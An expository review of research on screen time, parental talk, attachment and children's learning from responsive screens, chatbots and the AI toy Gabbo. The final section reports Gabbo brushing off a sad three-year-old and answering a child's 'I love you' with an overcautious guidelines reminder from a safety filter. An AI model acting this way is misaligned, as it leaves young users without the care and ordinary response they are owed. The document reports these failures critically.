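The most detailed recent evidence comes from Brushe, Haag and colleagues (2024), in *Screen Time and Parent-Child Talk When Children Are Aged 12 to 36 Months*. They recorded 220 families for one day at each of five ages. Their software labelled televisions and microwaves alike as electronic noise, so researchers listened to the flagged stretches in five-minute segments. They used theme tunes, characters' voices and a diary kept by the parent to decide whether the child was near a screen. This method would have missed silent screens, such as a phone that a parent was reading on.

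Average screen time rose from 88 minutes a day at 12 months to 172 at 36 months. The table shows how each count changed with one extra minute of screen time. The adjusted figures account for the child's sex and age, the mother's education, the main caregiver's psychological distress, the number of other children and how often the family did things like singing together.

| Age (months) | Adult words, unadjusted | Adult words, adjusted | Vocalisations, unadjusted | Vocalisations, adjusted | Turns, unadjusted | Turns, adjusted |
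| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | −5.2 | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 18 | −12.0 | −6.7 | −0.6 | −1.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 24 | −5.3 | −3.1 | +0.6 | −1.9 | −0.02 | −0.4 |
| 30 | −5.9 | −6.1 | +2.2 | −1.9 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 36 | −4.7 | −6.6 | +1.5 | −4.9 | +0.2 | −1.1 |

At 36 months, each extra minute of screen time went with 6.6 fewer adult words, 4.9 fewer vocalisations and 1.1 fewer conversational turns. Brushe and colleagues multiplied these figures by the average daily screen time of 172 minutes and calculated that a child could be missing 1,139 adult words, 843 vocalisations and 194 turns a day. That is about 7% of the adult words the average child heard, and about a quarter of the vocalisations and turns. The calculation assumes that every minute has the same effect, and the researchers note that talk might fall only above some threshold.

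This evidence doesn't prove that screens reduce talk, because it comes partly from comparing heavy and light viewers. A parent who is exhausted or working from home may both talk less and switch on more cartoons.

Two of the three figures also look too large. The average three-year-old took 734 turns in the 16 hours. Even if the child slept for four of those hours, that is only about one turn per waking minute, less than the 1.1 turns that each minute of screen time appears to remove. Similarly, the child made about 4.6 vocalisations per waking minute, against an apparent loss of 4.9. Screens could cause losses this large if they displaced unusually talkative moments or reduced talk after someone switched them off, but it seems more likely that part of the gap reflects differences between families or the way the statistical model works.

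The model is a concern because adjustment reversed some of the results. Before adjustment, three-year-olds with more screen time made more vocalisations and had about as many turns as those with less. Brushe and colleagues think family differences were hiding a loss, which is possible. But average vocalisations roughly doubled between 12 and 18 months and then grew slowly, while the adjusted model seems to fit the same growth every month, so it would predict too many vocalisations at age three. Judging by the terms the paper lists, the model has a separate screen-time estimate for each age but no separate baseline, so the estimate at 36 months could be too negative as a result.

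The finding on adult words is more reliable on both counts. Adult words hardly changed with age, the estimate at 36 months was similar before and after adjustment, and a loss of 6.6 of the roughly 23 adult words in a waking minute is believable.

### The same child on different days

An earlier recorder study dealt better with differences between families. In *Audible television and decreased adult words, infant vocalizations, and conversational turns* (2009), Christakis, Gilkerson and colleagues recorded 329 children aged 2 to 48 months on random days over up to two years. They compared days when a child heard a lot of television with days when the same child heard little. A mother's education and a family's general chattiness are the same on both kinds of day, so neither can explain the difference in talk.

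Each hour of audible television was associated with children hearing 770 fewer words from adults, 636 fewer from women and 134 fewer from men. Live Science's *TV Causes Learning Lag in Infants* puts the reduction at 7% of the words children heard from adults. Children's vocalisations were also lower by 0.26 standard deviations, and conversational turns by 0.22. The researchers thought some of the drop came from children being left alone in front of the set, and some from adults who were in the room but distracted by it.

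But days differ too, and when a toddler is ill or a parent has slept badly, the television may stay on because nobody feels like talking. The noise of the set could also keep the software from detecting speech, and Christakis and colleagues claimed only that children heard less "discernible" adult speech. HealthDay reported that the LENA Foundation, which develops the recorder, paid for the data collection, and that several authors had financial ties to it.

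### Switching the television on in a laboratory

An experiment can avoid the bad-day problem because the researcher, not the parent, decides when the television is on. Heather Kirkorian, a developmental psychologist, and her colleagues brought 51 children aged 12, 24 or 36 months, each with a parent, into a laboratory furnished as a living room. The children played with toys for half an hour with the television showing a programme for adults and half an hour with it off. Some pairs had the television on first and others second. The researchers asked parents to behave as they normally would in their free time.

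Parents spent about 20% less time talking to their children when the television was on, and were less active, attentive and responsive, according to ABC News' *Less TV Brings More Parent-Child Interaction*. In *The Effects of Background Television*, Pempek, Kirkorian and Anderson (2014) counted parents' words in sessions of the same design with 49 toddlers. Parents spoke 11 fewer words a minute when the programme was on, according to The Hill's *Toddlers, television and the troubling ‘word gap’*.

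| Study | Comparison | Children | Fewer adult words per minute of screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pempek, Kirkorian and Anderson | Same pair, television on and off in a laboratory | 49 | 11 |
| Christakis and colleagues | Same child, days with more and less television | 329 | 13 |
| Brushe and colleagues | Families and ages, adjusted, at 36 months | 220 | 7 |

The three figures are roughly the same size, although they don't measure quite the same thing. The laboratory count covers only words spoken to the child, while the recorders pick up any adult nearby. The Australian figure includes tablets and children's programmes as well as television for adults. Still, three different methods gave similar results, and one was an experiment, so it is fairly safe to conclude that a television in the room reduces how much parents say at the time.

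It is less clear that a day with television contains less talk overall. A parent who ignores a toddler for half an hour might make up for it at bath time, and a half-hour session could not detect that. The experiments also do not cover children absorbed in a programme made for them.

Kirkorian and Choi re-analysed the 51 pairs to examine how the children played. At 12 and 24 months, children spent less of their time playing with toys when the television was on. This was fully explained by parents joining in less actively, not by the total amount of parental disengagement. Three-year-olds played more with the television on. Toddlers under about three may therefore depend on an adult to keep a game going in a way that older children don't. Many makers of talking toys also set three as their starting age.

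### Family time over a whole day

Time diaries, in which families write down what a child did and with whom, cover the hours a laboratory session leaves out. Elizabeth Vandewater of the University of Texas and her colleagues found in diary data that children who watched more television spent less time interacting with their parents and siblings and less time in creative play (UT Austin, *Study supports limiting television time for children*, 2006). Older children who watched more also did less homework. Children who watched more did not read or play outdoors any less.

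An hour of television takes the place of an hour of something else, so a diary study is bound to find a negative link between television and some other activity. The useful result is which activities have that link, and the pattern is much like the one in the Canadian towns. But the diaries can't show what caused what. A child whose parents come home late may watch television because there is no one to talk to.

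### How much the lost talk matters for language

Brushe and colleagues used the same group of Australian families to estimate how much conversational turns improve a child's language. At 36 and 48 months, the children took a test of sentences, word endings and vocabulary that has an average score of 100 and an SD of 15. The analysis covers 296 families, but more than half had missing data, partly because some left the study or skipped a test, so the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. They weighted the data so that families with many and few turns resembled each other in things like the mother's education, the parent's language ability and the number of books at home. They then estimated what the average score would be if every child had the same level of turns from six months on.

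| Level of turns at every age | Estimated score at 36 months | Estimated score at 48 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5th percentile | 100.4 | 97.2 |
| 25th percentile | 101.8 | 100.0 |
| 50th percentile | 102.8 | 102.2 |
| 75th percentile | 104.7 | 105.5 |
| 95th percentile | 108.5 | 111.4 |

A three-year-old at the 50th percentile takes 257 more turns a day than one at the 25th, which is more than the 194 that the screen study attributed to an average day's viewing. A difference of 257 turns sustained from infancy corresponds to 1.0 point on language scores at 36 months and 2.2 points at 48 months, or 0.07 to 0.15 SD. So even if screens do remove 194 turns a day, they probably lower a typical child's language score by at most about 2 points.

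It could well be less, because children who like to talk get more replies, so some of the link between turns and language may run from the child to the parent. The researchers adjusted for much of what differs between homes but said that untangling this was beyond the study. They also counted turns without judging their quality. Marina Bazhydai, a developmental psychologist at Lancaster University, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at screen time and parent-child talk* (2024) that less talk with a caregiver might matter less if the screen content is educational and suits the child's age, and the Australian team did not record what the children were watching.

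### How psychologists measure attachment

Attachment is harder to measure than talk, which is easy to count. A child who is attached to someone uses that person for comfort and as a base for exploring, and this shows mainly when the child is a little frightened.

The standard test for babies, the Strange Situation, creates that mild fright. A parent and baby enter an unfamiliar room and go through eight episodes of about three minutes each. The parent leaves and returns twice, first leaving the baby with a stranger and then leaving the baby alone. *Early Parenting and Infant–Parent Attachment* describes this version for 14-month-olds.

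Coders then watch the two reunions on video and judge the baby by its behaviour there, not by how loudly it cried when the parent left. According to *Exploring Associations Between Infant Attachment, Maternal Sensitivity, and Attention to Maternal Emotion Expressions*, they score how strongly the baby seeks the parent, holds on, resists and avoids, each on a seven-point scale. A secure baby goes to the parent, calms down and returns to playing. An avoidant baby turns away, and a resistant one wants contact but fights it. Coders also look for disorganised behaviour, such as freezing, or crying for the mother and then quickly moving away from her.

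In a recent Australian cohort, described in *Infant and preschool attachment, continuity and relationship to caregiving sensitivity*, 59% of 314 one-year-olds were securely attached, 15% were avoidant, 9% resistant and 17% disorganised. At age four, 71% of 368 children were secure.

For older toddlers, researchers often use the Attachment Q-sort instead. An observer spends one to two hours with the child and mother at home and rates how well each of 90 descriptions of behaviour fits the child. The score, from −1 to 1, is how closely these ratings match the profile of a typical secure child, according to *Efficacy of parent-infant psychotherapy compared to care as usual*, a trial protocol. It shows how secure the child is but doesn't assign an attachment type.

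Both tests are noisy. In the cohort that used the 14-month procedure, two trained coders agreed on the four-way classification 77% of the time. *The Predictive Validity of the Strange Situation Procedure* reports that security at 12 and 18 months correlated at only 0.34 in an American study. Some of those babies will have changed between the tests, but a single 25-minute test is also a rough measure of a relationship.

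### Sensitivity and security

The best-studied predictor of attachment is the caregiver's sensitivity, which means noticing a child's signals, reading them correctly and responding quickly. It resembles the contingent reply described in earlier sections, but the reply must also be the one the child needed. *Maternal and paternal sensitivity* (2024), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 174 studies of 22,914 children and found a correlation of 0.25 between sensitivity and attachment security (95% range 0.22 to 0.28). The correlation was 0.26 for mothers and 0.21 for fathers.

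A correlation of 0.25 is modest. If both qualities follow a bell curve, about 58% of children with an above-average caregiver would be above average in security, compared with 42% of the others. The true relationship is probably stronger, because measurement error lowers the correlation, and studies that used the Q-sort or watched the caregiver for longer found a higher one.

There is some evidence that a mother's sensitivity and her child's attachment also change together. In the Australian cohort, children who lost a secure attachment to their mother by age four tended to have mothers who had become less sensitive, and those who gained one tended to have mothers who had become more sensitive. This is stronger evidence than a single measurement would give, although a family crisis could change both the mother and the child.

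### Why the two links do not multiply

These findings can be combined to estimate how screen time affects attachment security, though there are several reasons not to believe the result. The reasoning is that screens reduce talk, talk is part of sensitive care, and sensitive care predicts security. In the Australian recordings, a child with one SD more screen time (135 minutes) would have about 148 fewer turns, or 0.37 SD. Multiplying by 0.25 suggests that the child would be 0.09 SD less secure.

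Counting conversational turns doesn't measure a parent's sensitivity, because a parent can talk through a baby's distress or soothe the baby without speaking. For language, the two Australian studies at least share a middle step, since both counted turns with the same recorder. For attachment, there is no shared step, because the first study measured turns and the second measured sensitivity.

Even if turns and sensitivity were identical, two correlations do not fix a third. If screen time and sensitivity correlate at a, and sensitivity and security at b, then the correlation between screen time and security can lie anywhere in the range

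a·b ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = −0.37 and b = 0.25, the correlation between screens and security could be anywhere from −0.99 to +0.81. The product of a and b, −0.09, is the right estimate only if screens affect security through sensitivity alone and nothing else affects both screens and security. A family that watches films together, for instance, might have fewer conversational turns and still have a secure child.

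The ages don't match either. Psychologists usually run the Strange Situation between 12 and 18 months, but the calculation uses Brushe and colleagues' largest figures, which are for three-year-olds. At 12 months, they found no link between screen time and any of their three counts after adjustment.

Finally, the drop in talk in the experiments lasted only as long as the programme. Attachment theory, though, concerns what a child comes to expect from a caregiver over months. A parent who is distracted for an hour every evening may still answer nearly every cry.

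### Studies that measure both

Direct studies would avoid this guesswork, but there are few. Linder, Booth and colleagues (2022) noted in *Digital distraction or accessible aid* that people often advise parents against using media while feeding a baby, for fear of harming attachment, but that few studies had followed families over time to see whether such use does harm it.

Shawcroft, Coyne and colleagues (2024), in *Attachment security and problematic media use in infancy*, studied whether attachment predicts later media use, rather than the reverse. They measured attachment in infancy among 248 American parent-child pairs and looked at problematic media use, meaning use that disrupts a child's life, one and two years later. Securely attached infants seemed less likely to develop it. The researchers had expected responsive parenting during play or shared media use to explain this, but it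 did not.

A small experiment tests cause more directly, though it did not measure attachment. Myruski and colleagues told mothers to look at their phones briefly while with their babies. According to *The Technologically Mediated Motherhood Constellation*, the babies protested, became more upset and tried to get their mothers' attention, and they had not fully recovered after their mothers put the phones away. Babies clearly notice when a parent stops responding. But they also notice when a mother simply keeps a blank face, as in the older experiment that this one adapted, so the result doesn't show that phones have a special effect. A few minutes' distress also doesn't mean that a baby has become less secure.

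### Fussy babies

The Shawcroft result is a reminder that a child's behaviour may be a cause of screen use. Filipino parents in *Measuring effects of screen time on the development of children* said they needed screens to calm their children down. *Maternal Smartphone Use and Regulatory Disorders of the Infant* cites earlier studies in which parents were more likely to turn to their phones when they found parenthood frustrating or isolating. A baby's hours of crying could lead to more screen time, a more tired and less sensitive parent, and a worse score in the Strange Situation, even if the screens did no harm.

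There are good replies to this objection for talk. In the laboratory, the researchers decided when the television went on, so a baby's temperament could not affect the timing. Christakis and colleagues compared each child with itself, which rules out the effect of lasting fussiness but not of a fussy day. The Australian team adjusted for the main caregiver's distress, which removes part of a difficult baby's effect on a parent.

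The replies are weaker for attachment. One is that temperament predicts attachment only slightly. In the pooled data of *Attachment Relationship Quality With Mothers and Fathers and Child Temperament* (2024), children with more negative emotions were slightly but significantly more likely to have insecure-resistant relationships with more than one caregiver. A link this weak can't produce a strong false link between screens and insecurity, but any effect of screens may be just as weak.

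Another reply is to follow families over time, as McDaniel and Radesky did. They found that parents' device use predicted later behaviour problems in the child, and that the child's behaviour predicted more device use later, partly because the parent was under more stress. If that is right, in many families each makes the other worse, so neither is simply the cause of the other. But the study measured behaviour, not attachment, and a lasting problem such as money trouble could produce both links by itself.

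No one appears to have used a natural experiment to study screens and attachment. The studies of television's arrival that might have done so measured test scores, schooling, aggression, weight and voting instead, and most American homes already had a set by the time psychologists had a standard test of attachment. Such a study would also be expensive. To detect a difference of 0.09 SD reliably, researchers would need to test about 2,000 children with the new medium and 2,000 without, and trained coders would have to score each child's session. The average study in the 2024 meta-analysis had about 130 children.

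## Screens and programmes that answer the child

Television may be a poor guide to AI companions, partly because a companion replies to the child. Since the early 2000s, researchers have tested whether replies help children learn from a screen, using video calls, tablets, cartoon characters and, most recently, language models. Replies usually help, and from about the age of three they can come from a machine. The evidence for younger children is mixed, and researchers have barely begun to measure the bonds children may form with these machines.

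### A toy hidden on television

The video deficit is the finding that children under about three learn less from a screen than from the same lesson given in person. Georgene Troseth, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, and her colleagues studied it in two experiments with a hidden toy, which Lovato and Waxman (2016) describe in *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens*. In the first, some two-year-olds were in the room when an experimenter hid the toy, and others watched her on closed-circuit television. Each child then went into the room to find it. Those who had been in the room found the toy 77% of the time, and those who had watched on the screen found it 27% of the time.

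In the second experiment, every child learned the hiding place from a screen, but the experimenter first spent five minutes interacting with half of them through the screen. According to *Let's Chat* (Troseth, Strouse and colleagues, 2018), she played "Simon Says", chatted with the parent about things like the family pet, and told the child to look for a sticker under their chair. The other half watched a recording of her doing this with a different child. The first group found the toy 65% of the time and the second 35%. So two-year-olds can get information from a screen, but they seem to need a reason to think the information concerns them.

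*Learning from video* (Strouse and Samson, 2021) combined 122 comparisons of video with face-to-face teaching for children up to the age of six. On average, children learned less from video by about half a standard deviation, a deficit as large as the gain from the Perry preschool programme. The deficit was about half that size after the age of three (Education Week, 2020) and larger in hidden-toy experiments than in others. Strouse and Samson warn that the average may be too high, partly because studies that find no deficit may be less likely to be published.

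Children still learn something from screens. In a meta-analysis of 63 studies summarised by EdCentral, television and video raised young children's vocabulary in experiments, though by less than e-books did. According to *Effects of screen exposure on young children's cognitive development*, six-month-olds copy an action as well from a video as from a person, but by 12 months they need twice as many demonstrations from a video as from a person.

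### Mandarin from a person and from a DVD

Between 6 and 12 months, babies get much worse at telling apart speech sounds that their own language doesn't distinguish. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, tested whether a few hours of a foreign language could prevent this. They randomly assigned 32 American nine-month-olds to 12 sessions of 25 minutes with adults who spoke either Mandarin or English. The adults read from children's books, played with toys, looked the babies in the eye and called them by name.

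Afterwards the babies heard one Mandarin consonant repeatedly. Sometimes it changed to a similar consonant that English speakers find hard to tell apart from the first. If a baby turned its head when the sound changed, a mechanical toy started up, such as a bear that banged a drum. The ten babies who completed the Mandarin sessions and the test got 65.7% of the trials right, compared with 56.7% for the 11 who completed the English sessions and the test. Guessing would give 50%. The difference between the groups is about three correct answers in a test of 30 trials. The Mandarin group did about as well as babies raised in Taiwan.

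A second set of 32 babies got the same speakers, books and toys on DVD, with pictures or as sound only. The 28 who finished did no better than the babies who had heard only English, although they had heard about 50% more Mandarin syllables than the babies in the live sessions.

The experiments don't establish Patricia Kuhl's claim, in a University of Washington announcement, that babies can learn these sounds "but only if the language is produced by a human". The speakers on the DVD were human too, and no baby heard a machine that could respond. The live sessions also differed from the DVDs in several ways at once. The live speaker answered the baby, looked at toys that the baby could look at too, and held the baby's attention better, with an average rating of 3.5 on a five-point scale against 2.8 for the DVD with pictures and 1.5 for sound alone. The live and recorded sessions were separate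 experiments, so babies were not randomly assigned to a person or a recording.

Kuhl and her co-authors suggested that social cues made the difference, citing research on songbirds. Young zebra finches that can't interact with an adult bird usually fail to learn its song, but they do learn it if they can press a key to play it to themselves. This suggests that taking an active part may matter as much as company.

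### New verbs over a video call

Unlike ordinary television, a video call lets the person on screen respond to the child. The psychologists Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff taught 36 two-year-olds made-up verbs such as "meeping", which meant turning a toy in a certain way. They randomly assigned the children to learn from a person in the room, from a person on a video call, or from a recording of the person teaching a different child. The recorded teacher also smiled, paused and asked questions, but the timing was unrelated to what the child watching did.

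The researchers tested the children by playing two clips side by side, one of which showed the right action, and asking "Where is meeping?" Children who had learned in person or on the call looked longer at the right clip, but those who had watched the recording did not. The successful children also recognised the actions when new people performed them, according to *Responsive Interactions Key to Toddlers' Ability to Learn Language* (2013), a press release from the journal's publisher, SRCD. Roseberry's doctoral thesis, *Blicking through video chats* (2011), reported that children's attention to the teacher's eyes during the responsive lessons predicted how much they learned.

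With about 12 children in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the call and the live lesson. But the gap between these two and the recording fits other evidence that timing matters. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes an experiment in which nine-month-olds whose mothers replied to their babbling at the right moment began to babble in patterns that matched the mothers' speech. Babies who heard mistimed replies did not.

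### When a reply was not enough

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Let's Chat*, in which Troseth herself and her colleagues taught a new word to 176 toddlers aged about 24 or 30 months. A speaker looked into a bucket and said "Here's a modi!", while a second unfamiliar object was visible in a clear container. The child had to work out that the modi was the object in the bucket. The speaker was either in the room or on a screen. She either responded to the child, by using their name and waiting if they got distracted, or followed a script whatever the child did. A tester who did not know which object was the modi then asked for it four times, so a child who guessed would get two right on average.

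| Speaker | Average score out of 4 at 24 months | Average score out of 4 at 30 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the room, responsive | 2.64* | 3.09* |
| In the room, unresponsive | 1.95 | 2.95* |
| On screen, responsive | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| On screen, unresponsive | 2.18 | 2.00 |

An asterisk marks a score reliably better than guessing. The older toddlers learned from a person in the room who ignored them, but neither age group reliably learned from a person on a screen who responded to them.

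Troseth's team offered several reasons why Roseberry's pupils succeeded where theirs failed. Roseberry's pupils played with the teacher over the call before the lesson and heard each verb 12 times, whereas Troseth's toddlers heard "modi" four times with no introduction. Roseberry also tested her pupils on a screen, so they never had to apply a word from the screen to an object in their hands. Troseth's team collected its data before video calls were common in homes, and almost all its toddlers watched television every week, which may have taught them that people on screens are not talking to them.

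The result for the 30-month-olds is also less negative than it looks. With only 22 children in each cell of the table, the true average for the responsive screen could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 3.2, which includes both the score expected from guessing and the score of children taught by a responsive person in the room.

Strouse and Samson found that the video deficit was no smaller in studies with live video than in those with recordings. This may not count against the importance of replies, because a person on live video doesn't always reply to the child. In Troseth's first hidden-toy experiment, the children watched the experimenter live on closed-circuit television but mostly failed to find the toy, because she was not interacting with them.

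### Cartoon characters that wait for an answer

Children's programmes have long imitated conversation. In *Dora the Explorer*, Dora seems to look at the viewer, asks a question and pauses for a fixed time (Xu and Warschauer, 2021, *Using Conversational Agents to Support Science Learning From Animated Television Shows*). Such imitation may be good enough for some purposes. In *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* (2020), preschoolers learned as much from a recorded reader who left such pauses as from one on a video call or in the room, although they responded less to the recorded reader's prompts.

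Ying Xu, an education researcher now at Harvard, and her colleagues have worked with PBS KIDS, the children's service of American public television, on science episodes in which software lets the main character ask the child questions and respond to the spoken answers. In *Elinor's Talking to Me!* (Xu, Vigil and colleagues, 2022), children who watched a conversational episode did better on an immediate test of its science than children who watched the ordinary broadcast.

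That comparison can't separate the benefit of the replies from that of the questions, because the broadcast had neither. A later trial by Xu's team added a third version, in which the character asked the same questions but gave every child the same vague feedback after a fixed pause. Children who got real replies did better on the science test than both other groups, according to *Paper on conversational AI for science learning* (2024), an account on the website of Kunlei He, one of Xu's co-authors. They also talked more and gave better answers. *Analyzing Children’s Verbal Engagement with a Conversational Agent* reports that as the episode went on, children became more likely to answer the responsive character and less likely to answer the one that gave vague feedback.

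This is the clearest evidence that a machine's replies can teach children more than television does, because the questions were the same in both versions. It doesn't show whether the timing or the content of the replies made the difference, because the responsive character got both right.

Xu's team also compared a machine with a human partner in *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement* (Xu, Aubele and colleagues). A machine or an adult read a story to each child, and either talked with the child about it or simply read. The researchers assigned children at random within each school site, according to the trial's dataset, *Conversational agents for dialogic reading*. Talking with the machine improved children's understanding of the story, and the researchers attributed the gain to greater engagement.

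*Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*, by Cheng, Yin and colleagues, reports a trial in Beijing with the same four groups. The 148 children were nearly six on average and came from families with few resources. The chatbot helped them understand the story and learn words about as much as a human partner did. But the gain in comprehension was for children whose language was already stronger. If that pattern holds elsewhere, chatbots could widen gaps between children, as Thomas Cook feared *Sesame Street* would.

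Matching an adult in a trial is also easier than matching a parent, who knows the name of the child's dog and what happened at nursery that morning. The trials mostly tested children on a story or episode they had just heard, and learning from a screen can fade quickly, at least in toddlers. In *Sleep and Selective Memory Consolidation in Infants*, 15-month-olds could copy actions from a video straight away but not a day later, whereas they still remembered what they had seen a person do.

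### Story partners built on language models

Xu's 2022 studies came out before ChatGPT. A language model can follow a conversation almost anywhere a child takes it, but researchers have less control over what it teaches. The newest projects have mostly tested whether such systems work and whether children like them.

*Characterizing LLM-Empowered Personalized Story-Reading and Interaction for Children* (2025) describes StoryMate, a reading app. Its character introduces itself as Sparky, "your reading companion", asks the child's name, age and favourite topics, and then discusses the story and links it to real-world facts. The researchers asked children whether they liked the tool and whether they would like "a partner like this".

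*ELLA* (2026) comes closer to measuring learning. It describes a robot that tells children stories at home to teach particular words, such as "gumption". Children used the target words during the sessions, often to talk about their own lives, and parents heard them use the words later in play, shared reading and conversation. This matters because toddlers in the video studies struggled to apply words from a screen to real life.

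However, parents who know that a robot is teaching "gumption" will probably notice when their child says the word. Their reports also don't show how many of the words the child would have learned if a parent had read the same stories aloud. Measuring that would take a randomised comparison like those in Xu's trials, with tests weeks later.

### Whether the partner has to be a person

If only timing mattered, a machine that responded at the right moment would work as well as a person. Lovato and Waxman describe two experiments that come close to testing this, because no person responded to the child. In the first, children aged two and a half or three pressed a space bar to reveal where stuffed animals were hiding in the next room. They then found the animals as easily as children who had watched through a one-way mirror, and more easily than children who had watched a recording of the game.

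In the second, an actress on a tablet took objects out of boxes and named one of them. Children aged 24 to 30 months learned the name only if they had to touch the right box to see what was inside. They did not learn it if they could touch anywhere on the screen to continue, even though the video still paused until they did. At that age, therefore, the response had to follow from what the child was attending to, as well as be timed to the child's touch. Slightly older children learned the name even from a video that played without pausing.

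These results, together with Xu's, rule out the strong claim that only a person can teach a child. It is harder to dismiss the weaker claim that toddlers need someone beside them who treats the screen as worth talking to. Troseth and colleagues cite two studies in which toddlers learned more words from a video call when an adult next to them responded to the person on screen.

Parents can't always close the gap, though. In *2-Year-Olds Learning From 2D Media With and Without Parental Support*, toddlers whose parents joined in with a tablet lesson scored 0.74 SD lower than toddlers who saw a live demonstration, despite seeing each action three times instead of twice. The live scores came from a separate comparison group, so differences between the two groups of children may explain part of the gap.

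It is still unclear whether responsive machines can teach babies. Most of the machines that taught successfully were used with children aged three or older, and the youngest children were about two. The machines taught words, stories and science, which are very different from the speech sounds in Kuhl's experiment. The obvious next step would be to repeat that experiment with a third group of babies, who would hear Mandarin from a machine that responded to their looks and babbling. Without such a trial, a company has no good grounds for claiming that its talking toy teaches babies language.

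The answer may also change as children's experience changes. *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* cites evidence that children who had seen the show *Blue's Clues* were more likely to answer its characters, and that toddlers who used more apps and games learned better from media in general. But previous experience with video calls did not predict how well toddlers learned from them. A child who has had a talking toy since birth may expect machines to answer, unlike the toddlers in Troseth's studies.

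### Friends, teachers and other ties

The teaching trials measure what children learn, not whether they care about the machine. The best summary of evidence on whether they do is a review by Jayathilake and Ma (2026), *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*. Anthropomorphism means treating something that isn't human as if it were. The review covers 35 studies, published between 2022 and August 2025, in which people under 18 used chatbots built on language models.

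In 20 of the studies, researchers reported that children formed some kind of social tie with the chatbot. They treated it as a friend, a teacher, a teammate in a game or, in a few studies, something like a parent. In 12 studies, children explained the chatbot's failures in human terms. When it went silent, for instance, they thought it was hungry, tired or dead. In eight, researchers described what Jayathilake and Ma call "dual consciousness", in which a child knows that people programmed the chatbot but still asks whether it feels happy.

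These figures count studies, so a study of 30 children could count towards the 20 even if only one child called the chatbot a friend. Some chatbots also prompted this answer by introducing themselves as "your AI friend", and a child who repeats the word may be being polite or playing along.

A character's appearance seems to matter less than conversation. Ten studies used characters such as an emu, a tree or a lagoon, and children still attributed human qualities to them. Jayathilake and Ma conclude that making a chatbot look less human may do little to stop children treating it as a person.

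The review also covers two kinds of trust. The first is believing what a machine says. Children need this trust to learn from a machine, but it becomes a problem when the machine is wrong. In two of the studies, including one by Sunhyo Oh and colleagues on children's trust in AI, children tested what the chatbot knew. The second kind is confiding. In three studies, children or teenagers told chatbots intimate things such as secrets, family conflicts or suicidal thoughts because they felt the chatbot would not judge them. Xu's trials were not designed to detect this second kind, and a child who doubts a chatbot's facts might still tell it secrets.

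Most of the 35 studies lasted one session or a few short ones and compared children at a single point in time. Attachment develops over months, so such studies can record a child calling a chatbot a friend but can't show whether the child would go to it for comfort. Most of the chatbots were educational, and 28 studies used OpenAI's models, so the findings may not apply to products designed to keep a child company.

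The review's conclusions about age are its least secure. Jayathilake and Ma report romantic attachment and deliberate abuse of chatbots only among adolescents, but both findings come from a single study. They also write that the youngest children largely lack dual consciousness, which they regard as protective, yet their table lists two of its four forms at that age. They counted each study that covered several age groups towards all of them, so a ten-year-old's remark could be used as evidence about five-year-olds.

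Only a fifth of the studies (about seven) included children under about seven years old. Jayathilake and Ma call this a critical gap because children of that age are the most inclined to believe that objects are alive.

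## Talking AI toys for children under six

Makers sell AI toys for children as young as three, but hardly any research on chatbots has included children that young. Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson of the University of Cambridge filmed some children of this age with an AI toy for a study published in March 2026. The toy often misheard the children, talked over them or failed to go along with their games, but most of them liked it anyway. The study is good evidence of how one toy behaved, but it doesn't show what years with such a toy would do to a child.

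### Fourteen children and Gabbo

The toy was Gabbo, a blue plush figure from the Californian company Curio that looks like a Game Boy with legs. According to The Week's *Why AI-powered toys are ringing alarm bells*, it runs on an OpenAI chatbot and Curio calls it a "bright-eyed robot buddy". Older talking toys had fixed scripts. The doll Hello Barbie, for example, chose its replies from more than 8,000 recorded lines (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026, *If My Toy Could Talk*). Gabbo composes its own replies, so nobody can check them all in advance.

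The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how Goodacre and Gibson's team worked with Babyzone, an early-years charity, and filmed 14 children aged three to five playing with Gabbo at London children's centres. The project focused on poorer areas. Each session lasted 6 to 15 minutes, according to AcademicJobs, a university jobs site that summarised the study. The researchers then interviewed each child and a parent, and had the children draw to help the conversation along.

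The team also surveyed 39 people who work with young children, then ran focus groups and workshops with early-years staff and 19 leaders of children's charities.

### What went wrong

One three-year-old told the AI toy Gabbo, "I'm sad." It replied, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going", and asked what to talk about next. The software had misheard him as saying "you're sad", according to the design magazine Dezeen. But the toy still dismissed his sadness, and the researchers thought he may have concluded that it was unimportant. Goodacre worries more that children will take their feelings to a toy instead of a grown-up and get comfort from neither.

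When a five-year-old told Gabbo "I love you", the toy gave a different kind of bad answer: "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." The software probably heard the child correctly, and a safety filter produced wording too hard for a five-year-old to follow. Gibson told Dezeen that this may have been "overcompensation". She suggested that the toy could call the remark sweet, explain that it has no feelings like the child's, and offer a hug, but said researchers would need to try such a reply with families first.

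Restin (2026), in *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support*, reports that Gabbo also had problems with timing. It could not listen while talking, so children couldn't interrupt it, and it sometimes cut in when a child had paused for only a second. Several children became visibly frustrated. In the trials with cartoon characters, children learned more from replies that fitted what they had said than from vague ones after a fixed pause. A toy that starts talking halfway through a child's sentence can't give a fitting reply, so those trials probably overstate what Gabbo could teach.

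The toy also sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's, which made it hard for several people to play together. Social play is one way children learn to cooperate and to see things from someone else's side, according to the research summary in *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026). The mix-up may also reduce how much children learn. Toddlers in the video-call studies learned more words when an adult beside them joined in, but a parent who tries to help in the same way with Gabbo may only confuse it.

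Pretend play often broke down too. When a three-year-old tried to put Gabbo to bed, it told her that it never got tired. When she offered it an imaginary present, it replied, "I can't open the present", and changed the subject. An ordinary soft toy can't spoil a game like this because the child plays both parts. One game did work, a rocket launch in which the toy and a child took turns counting down to "Blast off!"

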